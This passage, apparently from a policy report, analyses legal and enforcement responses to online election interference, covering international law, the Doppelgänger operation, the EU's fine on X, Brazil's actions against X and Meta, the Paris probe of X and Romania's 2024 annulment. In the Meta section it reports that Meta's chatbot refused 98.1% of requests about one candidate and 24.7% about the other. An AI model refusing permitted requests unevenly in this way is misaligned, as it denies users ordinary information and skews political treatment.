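A target state can also hold another government responsible under international law without naming or catching any employee, but it must connect the campaign to that government and identify a rule that the campaign broke. A contractor's acts count as a state's own if the state instructed, directed or controlled them, and the leaked Doppelgänger files contain unusually good evidence of instructions.

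The most relevant rule forbids intervention in another state's internal affairs. In a 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a prohibited intervention must concern a choice that a state is entitled to make freely, such as its political system, and must use coercion. A national election clearly meets the first condition.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as coercion. On the narrow view, it means forcing a state to do something or depriving it of control. Changing the vote count or disabling the computers that hold the electoral register would qualify. Dishonest posts would not, because a voter who reads a thousand of them can still vote for anyone. Governments also often try to influence foreign voters, as when President Obama went to London in 2016 and urged Britons to stay in the EU. If influence were enough, such a speech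 would be unlawful, and so would much of the work of state-funded foreign broadcasters.

One argument for a broader view of coercion is based on secrecy. Voters could discount Obama's advice because they knew who he was, which is not possible when a fake account poses as a neighbour. The American lawyer Michael Schmitt has argued that the covert side of the 2016 campaign deprived voters of a free choice because they could not fairly assess what they were reading. Others argue that scale makes a campaign coercive, comparing a flood of false accounts to a takeover of the public debate through which a country reaches its decisions.

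This argument is strongest when the deception prevents people from voting, as when 3,000 accounts convince voters that polling stations have closed. It is weaker when the accounts spread true reports about a candidate's taxes, because readers are mistaken only about the source. The broader view also leaves unclear how much deception counts as coercion, and researchers can rarely measure a campaign's effect on votes. A threshold based on the operator's intention would not require that measurement, but it might condemn campaigns that nobody noticed.

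In 2021 Germany said that spreading disinformation could be comparable to coercion if it deliberately incited riots or civil strife that seriously impeded an election. That would cover very few of the campaigns described so far. Sánchez's government could call the Matryoshka videos hostile and dishonest, but it would have trouble showing that they coerced Spain.

A target state could instead allege a breach of its sovereignty, which does not require coercion. France and Germany treat sovereignty as a standalone rule that a cyber operation can break, while the United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule exists. Even among supporters of the rule, the usual examples of a breach are physical damage and interference with government functions such as running an election. False instructions about polling stations might qualify. Ordinary propaganda generally does not, according to the *Tallinn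 Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations.

International law also limits what a state may tolerate on its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. It based its decision partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

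In the invented case, the target state could tell country A about the account seller and ask A to act. If A knew and did nothing, it might be in breach, but only if the campaign violated the target state's rights, which again raises the dispute about coercion. States also disagree about whether this duty to act binds them for online activity, and a United Nations expert group endorsed a version of it in 2015 only as voluntary good conduct. If the government of B is the client, the duty adds nothing to the complaint. The duty would be most awkward for friendly countries whose companies had served the operator.

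Winning the legal argument would bring limited benefits. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction, which Russia is unlikely to do. A proven breach would allow the target state to take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the other state stop. But a government can expel diplomats without proving one. Proof of a breach matters more for acts such as disabling an operator's servers in another country, which may need to be justified as countermeasures.

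### Which measures stopped a campaign

The ratings in the table reflect how the measures affected the campaigns they targeted. "Raised costs" means the operator had to replace or redesign something.

| Measure | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU advertising rules and the platforms' withdrawal | Removed most paid political ads; disguised advertisers still got through, and free posts continued | Raised costs |
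| US ban on foreign election spending | Led to fines for a foreign-owned donor and the group that took its money | Punished a donation after the election |
| Singapore's orders | Hid three identified posts from local users within about a day | Stopped them in Singapore |
| Charges over the Internet Research Agency | Produced no trial of any Russian defendant | Named it |
| Charges over RT's payments in Tennessee | Closed the local company within days | Stopped that channel |
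| Seizure of Doppelgänger's domains | Took down 32 sites; the operators later built others | Raised costs |
| Britain's foreign interference offence | Led to no known conviction for online amplification | Unproven |
| Sanctions on the Social Design Agency and Structura | Left the operators working; may have complicated their dealings with suppliers | Named it and may have raised costs |
| International law | Gave states grounds for accusations and perhaps countermeasures | Named it |

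Rebuilding cost little compared with the operators' budgets. At roughly $15 a year each, 32 replacement domains would cost $480. Phone-verifying the roughly 1,050 accounts in Doppelgänger's October 2026 campaign would cost about $105 at Cambridge's average price for X. Rebuilding also takes staff time, and a seized site loses whatever search ranking and regular readers it had, but a state-funded team can keep working despite both.

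Naming an operator helps when someone able to act against it does so. Alethea recognised Doppelgänger in October 2026 partly because its earlier exposure had put its methods on record, and a hosting company can refuse a customer only if it knows who the customer is. Governments could make each accusation more effective by sending the account names, domains and payment details to platforms and suppliers on the day they make it, before the operator has time to move.

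## When the platform or its home government refuses

An official who gives a platform a list of fake accounts still depends on the company to act on it. Large companies usually cooperate because they want to keep their users and advertisers in the target state. But a company may refuse because it considers an order unlawful or because its owner is hostile to the government that issued it. Its home government may then support the refusal, as the United States has done since 2025 against the European Union and Brazil.

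A target state can fine the company, require it to keep a representative in the country, block its service or summon its managers in a criminal case. Governments tend to block the most defiant companies because blocking works even against those with no local assets or staff, but it also does the most harm to users.

### The American case against European rules

The House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff make the fullest version of the American complaint in *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). Drawing on internal documents that the committee subpoenaed from technology companies, they argue that the European Commission has spent a decade pressing platforms to tighten their rules and has thereby restricted what Americans can say at home.

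Their argument depends on the fact that most large platforms have one set of rules for the whole world. Platform staff say that separate national rules would be expensive, would require knowing where each user is at every login, and wouldn't work on anyone using a VPN. So when European regulators persuade a platform to change its rules, the change applies to Americans too.

The best evidence concerns TikTok, which began editing its worldwide Community Guidelines in 2023. An internal document described the changes as mainly related to compliance with the Digital Services Act. Among other things, the new rules restricted "media presented out of context". That could cover a genuine photograph with a misleading caption, so some Americans probably lost the ability to post material that their own government could not have banned.

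The claim that rules have to be global is weaker. X already hides accounts in Turkey while leaving them visible elsewhere. VPNs let people get around national blocks, but that is a problem for the European regulator and doesn't limit what Americans can read. TikTok could have kept two sets of rules and presumably found one cheaper. The staff also quote advice from a May 2025 Commission workshop that platforms should continuously review their global community guidelines, but the staff inserted the word "global" into the quotation.

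The staff also dispute that the EU's codes of conduct are voluntary, citing emails in which Google employees wrote that the company didn't "really have a choice" about joining. However, X left the disinformation code in 2023. The committee could reply that X later became the first company fined under the Act, but the fine was for breaching transparency duties, not for leaving the code.

The most awkward episode for the EU came during the 2024 American election campaign. Shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, warned Musk by letter that "spillovers" into the EU could lead the Commission to take measures against the platform. The Commission distanced itself from the letter, but a European official had put pressure on an American company over an interview with an American candidate.

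The EU generally answers that the Act covers services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called it the EU's "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). This is a good defence of the Act itself, because having users on a state's territory is about as clear a connection as international law requires, but it is a poor defence of Breton's letter or of informal pressure on rules that officials know apply worldwide. An election official can avoid most of this difficulty by asking in writing for measures that affect only users in the target state.

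In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country: Breton, who had left office, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of the four, Imran Ahmed, was a permanent resident of the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. The bans did not affect the fine, but they could deter the outside groups that election officials rely on for evidence.

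### X's fine in court

On 16 February 2026, the General Court, the first EU court to hear companies' challenges to the Commission, registered three actions against the €120 million fine. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) lists the applicants as Musk, X.AI Holdings, and, in a joint action, X Internet Unlimited Company and X Holdings. X Internet Unlimited Company is the Irish business that provides X in Europe. X.AI Holdings became X's parent in a 2025 merger.

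The main legal dispute is about who must pay the fine. The Commission treated Musk and his companies as a "single economic entity", an idea it borrowed from competition law, and held them liable together. X.AI Holdings objects that the Digital Services Act contains no such doctrine and that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the official notice of its case.

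The answer will affect the size of future fines. Suppose that only the Irish company of the invented €20 billion platform counted as the provider, and that its turnover were €4 billion. The maximum would fall from €1.2 billion to:

0.06 × €4 billion = €240 million

A group could lower its exposure further by moving revenue out of the Irish company. But under the Commission's interpretation, an owner's unrelated businesses might have to pay for the platform's breaches, and Musk's include a carmaker and a rocket company.

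On 24 September 2026 the United States applied to join two of the three cases on X's side, but not the one brought by X.AI Holdings. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice argues that the Commission exceeded the limits of territorial jurisdiction and ignored the principle that shareholders are not normally responsible for a company's conduct. The second argument is stronger, because it concerns Musk personally and companies that don't run the platform. The first has little force against a fine on an Irish company for services it provides in Europe.

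A less prominent part of the case matters more to election officials and researchers. X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission read too much into the duties to keep an archive of advertisements and give researchers public data. If the court agrees, researchers may lose part of the right that Democracy Reporting International enforced against X in Berlin.

ADF International, a Christian legal group that supports X's case, objects that the Commission acts as regulator, prosecutor and judge. The court can check that power by cancelling, reducing or increasing the fine, but a company may wait years for the result.

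There appears to have been no ruling on the case or the American application by early December 2026. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the General Court rejected challenges by Zalando, Amazon and, in October 2026, the pornography site Stripchat. Those cases concerned whether the services counted as very large platforms, so little can be inferred from them about fines. Zalando waited a little over two years for its judgment. At that pace X would get one in spring 2028, a year after the French presidential election, and an appeal could follow.

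The fine did not quickly change how X treated researchers. A week later, the company refused Democracy Reporting International's request for Hungarian election data.

A fine does not harm users unless the company withdraws a service. Of the four measures, it is also the least dangerous for a bad government to have, because a company with no local assets can ignore it. Russian courts imposed daily penalties on Google for blocking state channels on YouTube. By October 2024 the nominal total exceeded the output of the world economy, and Google had no prospect of paying it.

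### Brazil's suspension of X

In 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ordered X to block accounts that he considered a threat to democratic institutions. X's owner, Elon Musk, called the orders censorship. X closed its Brazilian office in August, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative there. Moraes gave the company 24 hours to appoint a new representative. When it did not, he ordered internet providers to block X from 30 August, and a panel of the court upheld the order.

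X gave in after several weeks. It blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid fines of about R$28.6 million, and on 8 October Moraes let it return. This is the clearest case of a state forcing a defiant global platform to comply. Brazil had unusual leverage because X had more than 20 million users there. X's owner would lose little if a country the size of Moldova blocked it.

Part of the money came from Starlink, the satellite internet company that Musk also controls, after Moraes froze its Brazilian accounts. Moraes therefore had to decide whether one of Musk's companies can be made to pay for another, which is the question now before the General Court. He decided it in days, without waiting for a full trial.

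The block lasted 39 days and covered the last five weeks before the first round of municipal elections on 6 October, so candidates lost a channel to voters when they most needed it. Moraes also set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who reached X through a VPN. Brazil's monthly minimum wage was then R$1,412, so one day's use could cost almost three years' pay at that wage. The block failed for many users for a time in September, after the company changed how it routed its traffic.

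Blocking X also hid every lawful post on it, while the operator of a bot network could open accounts elsewhere. The Digital Services Act sets a much higher bar for a ban. Peers describes the condition as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved.

A government can use blocking to protect its own manipulation, as Uganda's did in January 2021. Days before a presidential election, Facebook removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to the country's information ministry, under its rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The government then ordered internet providers to block social media. President Yoweri Museveni, who was seeking re-election, presented the block as a response to Facebook's action against his supporters.

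Requiring platforms to keep a local representative allows a different abuse, because it gives the government a person to threaten. Russia adopted such a requirement for large foreign platforms in 2021. On the first day of that September's parliamentary election, Google and Apple removed an app that recommended candidates to opponents of the ruling party, after Russian authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. A law could reduce this danger by having the representative receive orders but holding only the company responsible for obeying them.

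### Liability for bots, and the American response

Until June 2025, a platform in Brazil was generally liable for what users posted only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. That month, the Supreme Federal Court ruled that platforms are presumed liable for unlawful content in paid advertisements or in artificial distribution networks, meaning networks of bots, even if nobody has reported it. A platform can avoid liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.

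Few rules address automated amplification so directly. The platform has to show what it did, so the claimant does not have to find out what it knew. The rule applies only to unlawful content, so it would not cover the invented campaign's true reports about a candidate. The court also left election law and the electoral court's rules in place, and officials would normally use those first during an election campaign.

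American companies and the US government had meanwhile begun to act against Moraes. In February 2025 the video platform Rumble and Trump's media company sued him in a federal court in Florida. He had ordered Rumble to close the account of a Brazilian commentator living in the United States, and then had the platform blocked in Brazil when it refused to appoint a representative. The judge declined to issue an emergency order because she found that the companies had no duty to obey his orders. Brazil had not delivered them through the proper treaty channels, and nobody had tried to enforce them in the United States. Rumble therefore remained available to Americans and blocked for Brazilians, much as one would expect under the ordinary rule on enforcement jurisdiction.

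In July 2025 the US Treasury froze any American assets Moraes had, under a law meant for serious human rights abusers and corrupt officials. It cited censorship and the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. The sanctions did not change the judge's course, and the court convicted Bolsonaro in September. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in December. The EU also uses asset freezes against the contractors behind Doppelgänger, but these had not stopped the contractors' work either.

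### Meta and Brazil's 2026 run-off

Before Brazil's presidential run-off on 25 October 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's coalition complained to the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) that Meta was restricting the reach of its posts and those of its supporters. On 15 October a judge ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally (Associated Press, *Brazil's Lula wins electoral court challenge against Meta*, 2026). By the next evening, four of the court's seven members had voted to uphold the order (Richter, *TSE tem maioria para ordenar que Meta garanta isonomia a candidatos*, 2026).

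The order contained 17 instructions. The judge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, later assessed Meta's compliance in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). The table gives some of his findings.

| Instruction to Meta | Bellizze's finding |
|---|---|
| Lift mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account | Done |
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Done |
| Finish investigating 255 profiles flagged as inauthentic | Done late |
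| Suspend election ads bought by anyone except candidates and parties or their alliances | Done late |
| Stop reducing the reach of posts about either candidate, outside legal exceptions | Partly done; Meta offered general assurances |
| Apply one standard to both candidates in Meta AI, its chatbot | Partly done |
| Report within 48 hours what it had done | Not done |

According to Meta's own figures, its chatbot refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before the company made corrections. A badly designed filter could produce such a gap without anyone intending it. Bellizze made no finding that Meta had meant to favour either candidate, because that would have required strong proof and the fast procedure left no room for expert evidence.

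On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million, according to *Meta é multada em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisões do TSE* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. The fine covers three days at R$500,000 a day and six at R$1 million. Bellizze cited delay, incomplete compliance and unhelpful information, some of it in a foreign language. Meta's 2024 revenue was about $164 billion, or more than $300,000 a minute, so the fine equals less than ten minutes of revenue.

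The case took less than a month from order to fine, whereas the Commission had reached no decision on TikTok and Romania after nearly 22 months. Meta's Brazilian company helped, because the coalition could sue it directly. The main benefit came before the vote, when Meta repaired the campaign's advertising account and, belatedly, investigated the suspicious profiles.

The court was much less able to check whether Meta had treated the candidates equally. Meta supplied only some of the technical data on reach and delivery, and its consolidated report arrived after the run-off. Santana (2026), in *O caso Meta e o poder invisível do feed nas eleições*, argues that algorithmic distribution still escapes electoral scrutiny even though Brazil's rules on content and AI have advanced. The TSE case largely supports her. A court that wants to enforce equal distribution needs reach figures collected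 regularly before the dispute begins, much like the record of ranking changes the Commission has proposed.

Equal-treatment orders could also make it harder for platforms to act against bots. Platforms often limit a suspicious network's reach while they investigate, and a candidate whose supporters include such a network could call this discrimination. In this case the sitting president's coalition brought the claim, though his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, took part and the court was independent. A president who controlled the election court could use a similar order to restore the reach of accounts his own government ran.

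### The Paris criminal investigation

France has tried to pursue X's managers personally. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, traces the case to two complaints in January 2025, one of them from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament in President Macron's party. Bothorel alleged that changes to X's algorithm had reduced the range of views on the platform and that Musk had intervened in its management. Prosecutors opened a formal investigation that July, and the allegations included manipulating the algorithm for foreign interference. X refused to give them access to the algorithm and called the case political.

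Police searched X's Paris office in February 2026, and prosecutors invited Musk and the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to interviews on 20 April. Two days before the interviews, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (Sultan and Hummel, 2026) described a letter, first reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, in which the US Justice Department refused to assist. The department reportedly accused France of using criminal law to regulate a "public square" in a way contrary to the First Amendment. The prosecutors said they knew of no such letter.

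Musk did not attend. In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, the stage before a possible trial. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The judges do not appear to have taken either step so far. Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for formal investigation in August, in a book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

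By May the case had largely shifted away from elections. Of the nine groups of suspected offences, several concern sexual images of children and adults or the misuse of personal data, and none mentions foreign interference. The original complaint remains as a charge of distorting the operation of a data processing system. That offence comes from a 1988 anti-hacking law, so prosecutors may have to convince a court that a company can unlawfully distort its own software. The image charges are easier to explain to a jury or a foreign government, but a conviction on them would establish nothing about political amplification.

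A summons has more effect on someone who needs to enter the country. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of Telegram, when he landed near Paris in August 2024, and within weeks Telegram said it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid requests. A commentary in Lawfare points out that Durov is a French citizen, while Musk has American citizenship and a government that shares his outlook. Even so, a warrant could make it risky for Musk to visit France or any country willing to hand him over. X still operates in France, so users have lost almost nothing, though the prosecutors' office has stopped posting on the platform.

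The French government has made it harder for the prosecutors to present the case as purely legal. AFP's *France accuses Musk of online harassment, warns of election meddling* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, accused Musk of running online harassment campaigns against European leaders and warned of interference in the 2027 presidential election. Barrot does not direct the investigation, but X's lawyers can quote him. His complaint also concerns Musk's posts under his own name to 241.5 million followers, which none of the rules on bots or fake accounts would prohibit.

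Other governments have used police against a platform for exposing manipulation. In May 2021 Twitter attached a "manipulated media" label to a post by a spokesman for the BJP, India's ruling party. Delhi police then went to the company's offices to serve a notice about the label. Such a visit is much more threatening to Twitter's Indian employees than a summons to Paris is to Musk.

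## Annulling the vote: Romania in 2024

If a platform acts too late or not at all, the target state can still annul the vote. This needs no cooperation from abroad, because a state has full authority over its own elections, but it cancels the votes of people who never saw the campaign. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election on 6 December 2024, after the first round. VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) calls it the first major democratic election in Europe to be annulled over suspected foreign interference.

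### From the first round to the ruling

Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist independent, polled below 1% between 30 October and 5 November, and at 10.6% on 20 and 21 November. On 24 November he won the first round with 22.94%, more than two million votes. Elena Lasconi, a reformist, came second, and a run-off between them was due on 8 December.

Two losing candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round. The Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Meanwhile, the intelligence services had briefed the Supreme Council of National Defence, and on 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified their notes. Two days later the Court reopened the case on its own initiative, and its nine judges unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the run-off.

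### What the intelligence notes contained

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated back as far as 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Every account had its own internet address, which the service took as a sign of concealment, but 25,000 separate supporters would mostly have separate addresses too.

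Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece, ridicules the 797 accounts for being older than TikTok. An ordinary explanation is that the company merged an older app, Musical.ly, into TikTok in 2018 and users kept their accounts. Their age is therefore weaker evidence of a network planted years in advance, although their sudden activity still needs explaining.

The evidence of coordination is much better. Georgescu's supporters received instructions on a Telegram channel about what to post, which hashtags and emoji to use, and how to edit copied videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. TikTok examined 1,183 accounts that used one campaign hashtag in all their videos. It found that 76 existed only to promote Georgescu and associated the rest with real people who had volunteered. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National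 Defense* (2024) reports TikTok's assessment that the campaign consisted of "coordinated volunteers" and used no bot farms on the platform. A bot disclosure law would hardly have applied to such people.

TikTok later found something closer to a conventional bot network. VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, reports that the company removed three networks in Romania in December 2024. A supplier of fake engagement ran one of them, which had 27,217 accounts and promoted Georgescu and the far-right party AUR. VIGINUM adds that this network mainly supported AUR and posted more comments than videos. At Cambridge's average price for TikTok, verifying that many accounts would have cost about $3,000. The network was similar in size to the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence note, but this does not show that they were the same accounts.

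### Who paid

TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian citizen, had paid $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November. The intelligence service put his total donations at more than €1 million.

A separate campaign recruited more than 100 influencers through FameUp, a Romanian marketing platform. They followed a script that urged people to vote and described an ideal president without naming one. Coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. VIGINUM concluded that the influencers did not know what they were taking part in. The rate was about €78 for an account with 20,000 followers, so hiring all the influencers, who had eight million followers combined, would have cost about €31,000.

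FameUp named its clients as Progresia and Fundament, but VIGINUM found no trace of either. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for the influencer campaign through an agency. The party denied intending to help Georgescu. If Snoop was right, a rival party's money helped promote Georgescu, and the most sophisticated part of the operation began as a domestic campaign that somebody else exploited.

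The South African company FA Agency also offered influencers €1,000 per video. *Le Monde* found that it was a front for a gambling marketing group with a Polish branch. VIGINUM traced technical links from there to Zlodei, a Ukrainian advertising firm whose head had publicly supported Ukraine against Russia. The client could still have been Russian, since a marketing firm may not know or care who is paying. VIGINUM concluded that whoever commissioned the campaign remained unknown.

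### What was alleged about Russia

Romania's Foreign Ministry said the notes revealed "unprecedented and significant foreign interference", according to Agerpres (2024), but the evidence in them is weaker than that. The Foreign Intelligence Service compared the methods with those of earlier Russian operations, including in Moldova. The domestic service wrote only that a state actor had allegedly coordinated the accounts. It also counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and thought their scale suggested a state was responsible, but said it had no clear data on the attacker or on any effect on the election.

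Some later accounts leave out the doubt. *France’s cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania’s vote*, an article on the news site Universul.net, credits VIGINUM with uncovering a Russian operation, but VIGINUM's own text does not support that claim.

Prosecutors opened a case in December 2024 without naming suspects, according to Stiripesurse's *DIICOT opens criminal case in connection with electoral campaign of Calin Georgescu*. They later accused Peșchir of 265 counts of voter bribery. In September 2025 they indicted Georgescu over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, which he denies. Prosecutor General Alex Florența said at the time that Russia had waged a hybrid campaign against Romania. The charges against Georgescu concern what happened after the vote, so a conviction would not establish that the first round was invalid.

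| Claim | Evidence | Status by the time of the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters coordinated their posts | Telegram instructions; TikTok's data | Established |
| Peșchir paid people who promoted Georgescu | TikTok's confirmation of $381,000 | Established |
| Somebody ran a large network of fake accounts | TikTok's removal of 27,217 accounts | Suspected; TikTok reported the removal later |
| Georgescu arranged the payments | His declared budget of zero, which proves no order from him | Alleged |
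| Russia directed the campaign | Similar methods; an unnamed "state actor" | Alleged |

### Unequal visibility

The Constitutional Court of Romania concluded in *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) that the whole election was invalid. The judges reasoned that one candidate had gained an unfair advantage in visibility and hidden the cost of his campaign, and that voters had been unable to form a free opinion as a result. They named neither Georgescu nor any foreign state, although they wrote that elections must be free of interference by state and non-state bodies.

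On visibility, the Court relied on two points: Georgescu's campaign material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires, and TikTok had favoured him. The missing labels are well documented. On 20 November the Central Electoral Bureau ordered his unlabelled material removed. TikTok received the order at 08:00 the next day and confirmed almost 30 hours later that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The intelligence service found some still available there on election day.

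According to the service, TikTok restricted posts marked as political, so candidates who followed the rules lost reach to Georgescu, who didn't. TikTok called the claim that it had treated his account differently "categorically false". The Court accepted the service's version without hearing TikTok. It also wrote that Georgescu's exposure had reduced his rivals' exposure in direct proportion, but gave no figures for any candidate.

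His rise on the platform was dramatic. VIGINUM cites a count of 73.2 million views in seven days for a hashtag of his name. That is about eight views for each of Romania's almost nine million TikTok users, but some views may have come from abroad or from fake accounts, and many people were probably watching out of curiosity.

In its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that success on social media does not itself show that a candidate broke the rules. The Commission declined to judge the Romanian case, so critics who say it condemned the ruling overstate its position. Its standards are still useful for testing the Court's reasoning.

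### Undeclared spending

Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign. The Court thought this was incompatible with a campaign of that size, and somebody had very likely spent a good deal on it.

Whether the spending was Georgescu's is a separate question. The Venice Commission pointed out that a judge has to decide when online support by others counts as part of a candidate's campaign. If Peșchir acted alone, Georgescu's declaration could have been true, although Peșchir may still have broken the law. If a rival party paid for the influencers, there is even less reason to count that money as Georgescu's. The ruling does not address either possibility.

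The defence of annulment is that voters suffer the same harm whoever pays. The Venice Commission accepted that courts can consider support from third parties, including foreign ones, and that unlawful financing can justify annulment in extreme cases. A court annulling on that ground would have to identify the rule the third party broke and connect the money to the result. False accounts alone are normally dealt with by a fine or prosecution.

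### Misled voters

The judges held that voters had been misinformed, but they did not identify a false statement by Georgescu or his supporters. The deception concerned the promotion itself, which made paid or organised support look spontaneous.

This is a real harm, particularly on a platform where people do not look for news. The European Journalism Observatory's *Romania*, which argues that the campaign prevented a free vote, notes that news on social media reaches people without their seeking it. A user who opens TikTok for cooking videos has little reason to wonder who arranged the political comments underneath.

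It is much harder to say how many votes the deception changed. A voter may have seen a misleading comment, watched Georgescu's own speeches and decided she agreed with him. The Venice Commission found it hard to see how the content of candidates' campaign messages could justify annulment under European human rights case law, so a court would need to rely on hidden funding or coordination.

### From irregularities to an invalid vote

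European standards allow annulment only if irregularities may have affected the outcome. The Venice Commission considered it too demanding to require proof that they had, but wanted them to raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. It listed Romania among the countries whose law appears to set a stricter test, that an effect is more likely than not. A court acting on its own initiative has to explain why it is convinced.

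The Constitutional Court did not do this. It found that the irregularities had distorted the vote, but never compared their likely effect with the margin. The official results would have allowed at least a rough comparison. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu. If his extra supporters would otherwise have stayed at home, the campaign had to produce about 350,000 votes to put him in the run-off, or one in six of those he received. As a share of all TikTok users in Romania, that is:

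350,000 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 3.9%

That figure is not absurd, especially for a candidate who campaigned almost entirely online. The race for second place was even closer, with Lasconi beating Ciolacu by fewer than 3,000 votes, so a small disturbance could have changed who faced Georgescu. The Court could therefore have reasonably argued that the outcome was in doubt, but it would also have had to separate the effect of unlawful promotion from that of lawful enthusiasm.

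Austria's annulment of its 2016 presidential run-off rested on firmer numbers than Romania's, because a court can count mishandled ballots but not the people influenced by TikTok. Austrian officials had mishandled about 78,000 postal ballots, and the winning margin was about 31,000, though there was no evidence that anyone had falsified votes.

### A hearing, and the use of intelligence

The Venice Commission recommended that courts hear affected candidates before annulling an election, even when acting on their own initiative, and that they not rely solely on classified intelligence. Romania had declassified the intelligence notes, but publishing an agency's summary does not let a candidate or journalist check the data behind it. APADOR-CH, a Romanian human rights group, argues in its article *Venice Commission* that the annulment violated these procedural standards and that the Court should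 reconsider the annulment. Georgescu complained that he had no chance to refute the accusations.

The court's reversal within four days made matters worse. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" for a state governed by the rule of law. In the court's defence, the evidence became public only on 4 December. The deadline for complaints had already passed, as PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election* notes, so a court limited to complaints might have been unable to consider it. The Venice Commission wanted legislation to let courts consider late evidence. Such evidence justified reopening the case, but the court should still have held a hearing before deciding it.

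No outside court has settled the dispute over the annulment. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), three judges of the European Court of Human Rights declared Georgescu's application inadmissible because the Convention's right to free elections covers legislatures, and Romania's president is not part of one. The judges therefore did not rule on the annulment itself.

### The 2025 rerun

In March 2025, election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun, although no criminal court had convicted him. Most countries that the Venice Commission surveyed in 2009 did not exclude a candidate whose violations had caused an annulment. George Simion, the leader of AUR, won the new first round on 4 May with about 41%. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat him in the run-off on 18 May with 53.6%, more than five months after Romania had planned to elect a president.

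The annulment did not stop manipulation on TikTok. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* identified 323 accounts impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks it monitored before the May vote. Before the run-off, the London company Refute detected about 32,500 videos with slogans promoting Simion or Georgescu, many of them inauthentic copies, according to *Romanian diaspora targeted by large-scale TikTok operation ahead of presidential runoff*. Refute sells services against disinformation, and its count includes genuine supporters' posts, but together the two findings suggest that the annulment did not deter operators. They lose little when a vote is annulled, and some may regard a cancelled election as a success.

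### Publishing the evidence

The Commission's investigation of TikTok could supply some of the data the Court lacked, but it remains open. On 15 September 2026 the European Parliament adopted its special committee's report on protecting democracy by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions. The report cites Romania in arguing for stronger European defences against interference, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania”* (2026).

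The same day, the committee's chair, Nathalie Loiseau, called on the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into platforms, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). She has a good case, because Romanians had an election annulled partly over claims about TikTok's recommender system, and the company and the Commission hold the data that could confirm or refute those claims. The Commission could publish how many real users saw the coordinated posts while still withholding trade secrets and personal data.

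### Tests for another annulment

A court asked to annul another election would need proof of conduct, scale and effect, and would have to consider whether a less drastic remedy was still available.

The court should state which rule was broken and on what evidence, and give the candidate and the platform a chance to respond. It does not need to name a foreign government, since a breach of financing rules harms the election whoever committed it. But if the court cites foreign direction as a reason, it has to prove it.

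To judge scale, the court needs to know how many real voters in the country saw the unlawful material, not a count of accounts. Election law could require platforms to preserve this data from the start of the campaign and hand it over within a day or two of a court's request.

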